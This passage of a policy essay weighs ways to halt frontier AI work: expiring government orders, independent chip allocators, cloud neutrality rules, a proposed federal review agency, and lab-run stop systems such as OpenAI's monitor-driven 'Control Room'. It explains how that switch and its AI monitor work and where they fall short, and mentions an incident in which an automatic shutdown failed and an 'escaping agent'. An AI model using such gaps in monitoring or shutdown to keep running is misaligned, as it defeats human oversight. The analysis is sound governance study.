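*Expiry* helps because officials have to justify renewing the order, and it ends if they do nothing. If the order in the example had lapsed after 30 days, Lab E would have completed a third of a run on its own chips. With everyone's chips it would have completed 1.7 runs, so a short order also needs a rule against giving idle machines to an exempt lab. But the danger may outlast the order. If Barnett and Scher are right that a halt may have to last decades, automatic expiry gives its opponents a chance to end it at every renewal. A government could require more approvals at each renewal, so that one agency could stop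 the labs for three days but only a legislature could stop them for a year.

*An independent allocator* would separate the decision to fund a lab from the decision to give it chips. In the earlier example, where a government program denied chips to Lab D, an official needed to influence only one manager. If a separate board held the chips, the official would have to persuade two offices, and the board could see that Lab B had received chips for a weaker result. Europe's division of supercomputer time between EuroHPC and the host countries works a little like this. The funder would lose some ability to move chips quickly to the most promising work. The board's budget and appointments would also have to come from outside the funder, or the funder could use them to control the board.

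*Neutrality duties* would require cloud companies to treat similar customers alike. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes them as part of a law modeled on utility regulation, together with *structural separation*, which limits a company's right to compete with the customers it supplies. The paper says the FTC found that large cloud companies prioritized companies they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips. In the example, a neutral cloud company couldn't give the idle chips to its own lab or to one it partly owned. But neutrality wouldn't protect against the government, because a neutral company would still have to obey a lawful order to stop four labs out of five.

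### Rasser's review agency

Rasser's July 2026 proposal combines several of these rules. It responds to the June order against Anthropic, which followed Amazon's private report to a cabinet secretary. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, and to give the government a narrow power to act on the findings.

Every lab would face the same process. The agency would normally spend up to 30 days reviewing a model before release. If someone reported a serious, urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to check the report. It could then order a temporary remedy, and would have 30 days to get independent confirmation and explain its decision in writing. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and a court could review it. The remedy would depend on the problem. A minor jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while a model with dangerous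 abilities and weak safeguards might be restricted to selected users.

Labs spend months testing a new model, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would only be checking one specific claim about a model it already knew. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year.

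Critics object that politicians or the companies could capture such an agency. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that federal gatekeeping "invites political capture" and points to China, where light registration rules for algorithms grew into broader controls. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, asks who would have the final say if government testers and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe.

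Rasser answers that the present system is already captured, because the outcome in June depended on which chief executive could call which secretary. The proposal adds fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, limits on movement between the agency and industry, competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress rather than company fees. Congress would also have to renew the agency periodically.

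This is a good argument that the agency would be better than what happened in June, but a weaker one that it would be safe under a President determined to misuse it. Fixed terms help only if the courts enforce them, and a captured agency with clear legal powers could do more harm than officials who have to stretch an export law. The written findings may be the most valuable safeguard, since an agency that restricted four labs and spared the fifth would have to publish its reasons.

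Rasser's proposal mainly concerns which models a lab may release and to whom. If the danger came from training a new model or using one inside the lab, the agency might need more powers, and Congress would have to decide whether suppliers should enforce the agency's orders.

### Halts that the labs operate themselves

An AI lab can halt its own models without going through a supplier or an official. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company tries to contain its models from training to release. OpenAI's research computers now have a central system called Control Room, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

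凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how Control Room works. A separate AI model monitors the research models' reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. An old permission can stay in temporary storage for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the research jobs it covers.

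With the central check, OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each researcher to build a stop button into each program. That matters when research can involve 10,000 agents working together, the number 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI used on a famous mathematical problem. In the September incident, according to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Control Room would shorten the time it takes to stop a job, but not the time it takes to notice a problem.

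If every lab had its own switch, no outsider would gain the power to stop them all. A lab could respond to an escaping agent in seconds instead of waiting for a 72-hour review, and it wouldn't have to show a competitor or an official what the agent had been working on. Misuse of one lab's switch wouldn't stop the other four labs.

The arrangement also requires a great deal of trust in OpenAI. Control Room can stop a job only after someone at OpenAI, or a system OpenAI built, decides that it should. An internal safety group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the organization that would lose money from a long halt. Control Room also may not stop everything a halt would need to stop. It works by refusing requests for model output, and the early stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, doesn't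 depend on such requests. OpenAI can stop that work in other ways, as it did in September, but the 35-second figure may not apply. A halt at OpenAI also wouldn't stop work at Google or xAI.

Outsiders could check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They should see much more than a cloud company can learn from power readings, which might show that a whole cluster had stopped but not that a single job had. But OpenAI started this pilot and can presumably end it. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) accepts that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" and asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*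 proposes combining joint action by the labs with government measures, but leaves the details for later.

An outside authority could combine them by sending the same public order to all the labs. Each lab would stop its own work, and assessors would check that it had. A supplier would cut off a lab only if the lab refused to stop and a court approved the cutoff. Suppliers would then have no reason to act in most halts, and if the order left out one lab, the other four would notice.

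None of this would stop a faction inside a lab. A chief executive who controlled both the monitoring and the stop system could keep a secret project running while halting every other project in the company within 35 seconds.
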